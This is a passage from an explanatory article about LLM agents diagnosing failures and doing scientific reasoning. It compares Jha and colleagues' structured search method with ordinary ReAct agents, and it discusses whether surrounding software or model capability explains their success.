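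Jha and colleagues tested the method on 35 simulated failures, running each three times. They compared it with an ordinary agent that used ReAct, a standard loop in which the model reasons in writing, acts and reads the result. The table shows the percentage of true causes that each version found in most of its runs.

| Version | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 11.4 | 74.3 | 28.6 |
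| Ordinary agent with the method written in its instructions | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The program, without messages between components | 82.9 | 85.7 | 77.1 |
| The full method | 88.6 | 94.3 | 88.6 |

Most of the gain came from having a program run the search. Passing on changed labels added less for these models, but it raised GPT-OSS-20B, a weaker model, from 40% to about 66%. Merely describing the method to the agent made results worse, probably because the model had to keep track of the search while diagnosing.

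Jha and colleagues found that the ordinary agents seldom ignored evidence they had fetched and more often failed to fetch it. The method therefore mainly improves the search for evidence, and its results are less informative about agents that read a contradicting result and continue as before. It can also use more computing power. GPT-5.1 read about 1.8 million tokens per attempt with the method and 0.8 million without it, though Gemini 3 Flash read fewer with it.

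### Is the software or the model responsible?

These gains seem to conflict with a study of scientific agents in which Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that better surrounding software alone can't repair the way agents reason, and that developers will have to train models to reason better. They measured how well each model reasoned in each subject. This ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance in success that their statistical model could explain, and the choice of software for only 1.5%.

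The 1.5% comes from comparing only ReAct and a similar loop in which the model calls tools in a structured format. The two differ mainly in how the agent expresses its actions, and neither makes it record a prediction or re-examine a belief. Because they are so similar, the choice between them would explain little of the variation in results even if other software could help.

When the software differs more, the same calculation can show that it matters more than the model. Jha and colleagues ran four models both as ordinary agents and with their full method. Across those eight results, the software accounts for about 71% of the variance in the share of causes found, and the model for 17%. The remaining 12% comes from the software helping some models more than others. The score of GPT-OSS-120B, which Ríos-García and colleagues also tested, rose from 5.7% as an ordinary agent to 88.6% with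 the full method.

Neither percentage applies to agents in general, and the tasks also differ. Jha's software starts with a map of the connections that matter, and CUPMEM starts with a list of headings. An agent identifying an unknown molecule has no such map, and much of its job is to work out how the evidence and the possible structures are connected. Software may therefore help most when its designers already know roughly which beliefs affect which others. Similarly, models in the gene-network experiment did well when they were given the predictions and badly when they had to derive them.

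One finding by Ríos-García and colleagues extends beyond their two loops. Agents trying to identify molecules or ions improved only when given nearly all of a successful earlier run. But being given part of a solution doesn't make an agent compare each new result with its hypothesis, so software that does make it do this could still help. The results with GPT-4.1 suggest that such software still needs a capable model. Takahara and Mizoguchi similarly regard software and model as complementary.

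A fair comparison would run several models with both ordinary and specialised software, at the same cost and with the same background information. In Jha's tests, for example, the ordinary agent could have received the same bundles of logs in the same order as the program's model. Any remaining difference would come from how the two handled the evidence. People other than the software's designers should choose the tasks, which should include controls for over-revision.

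Running the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol on the ion-identification tasks, which have known answers, would be a good start. If agents using it revised their beliefs more often and identified more ions correctly, that would suggest the 1.5% came from comparing two similar loops. If they revised more often but identified no more ions correctly, the protocol would still make their reasoning easier to audit, but the case for changing how developers train the models would be stronger.
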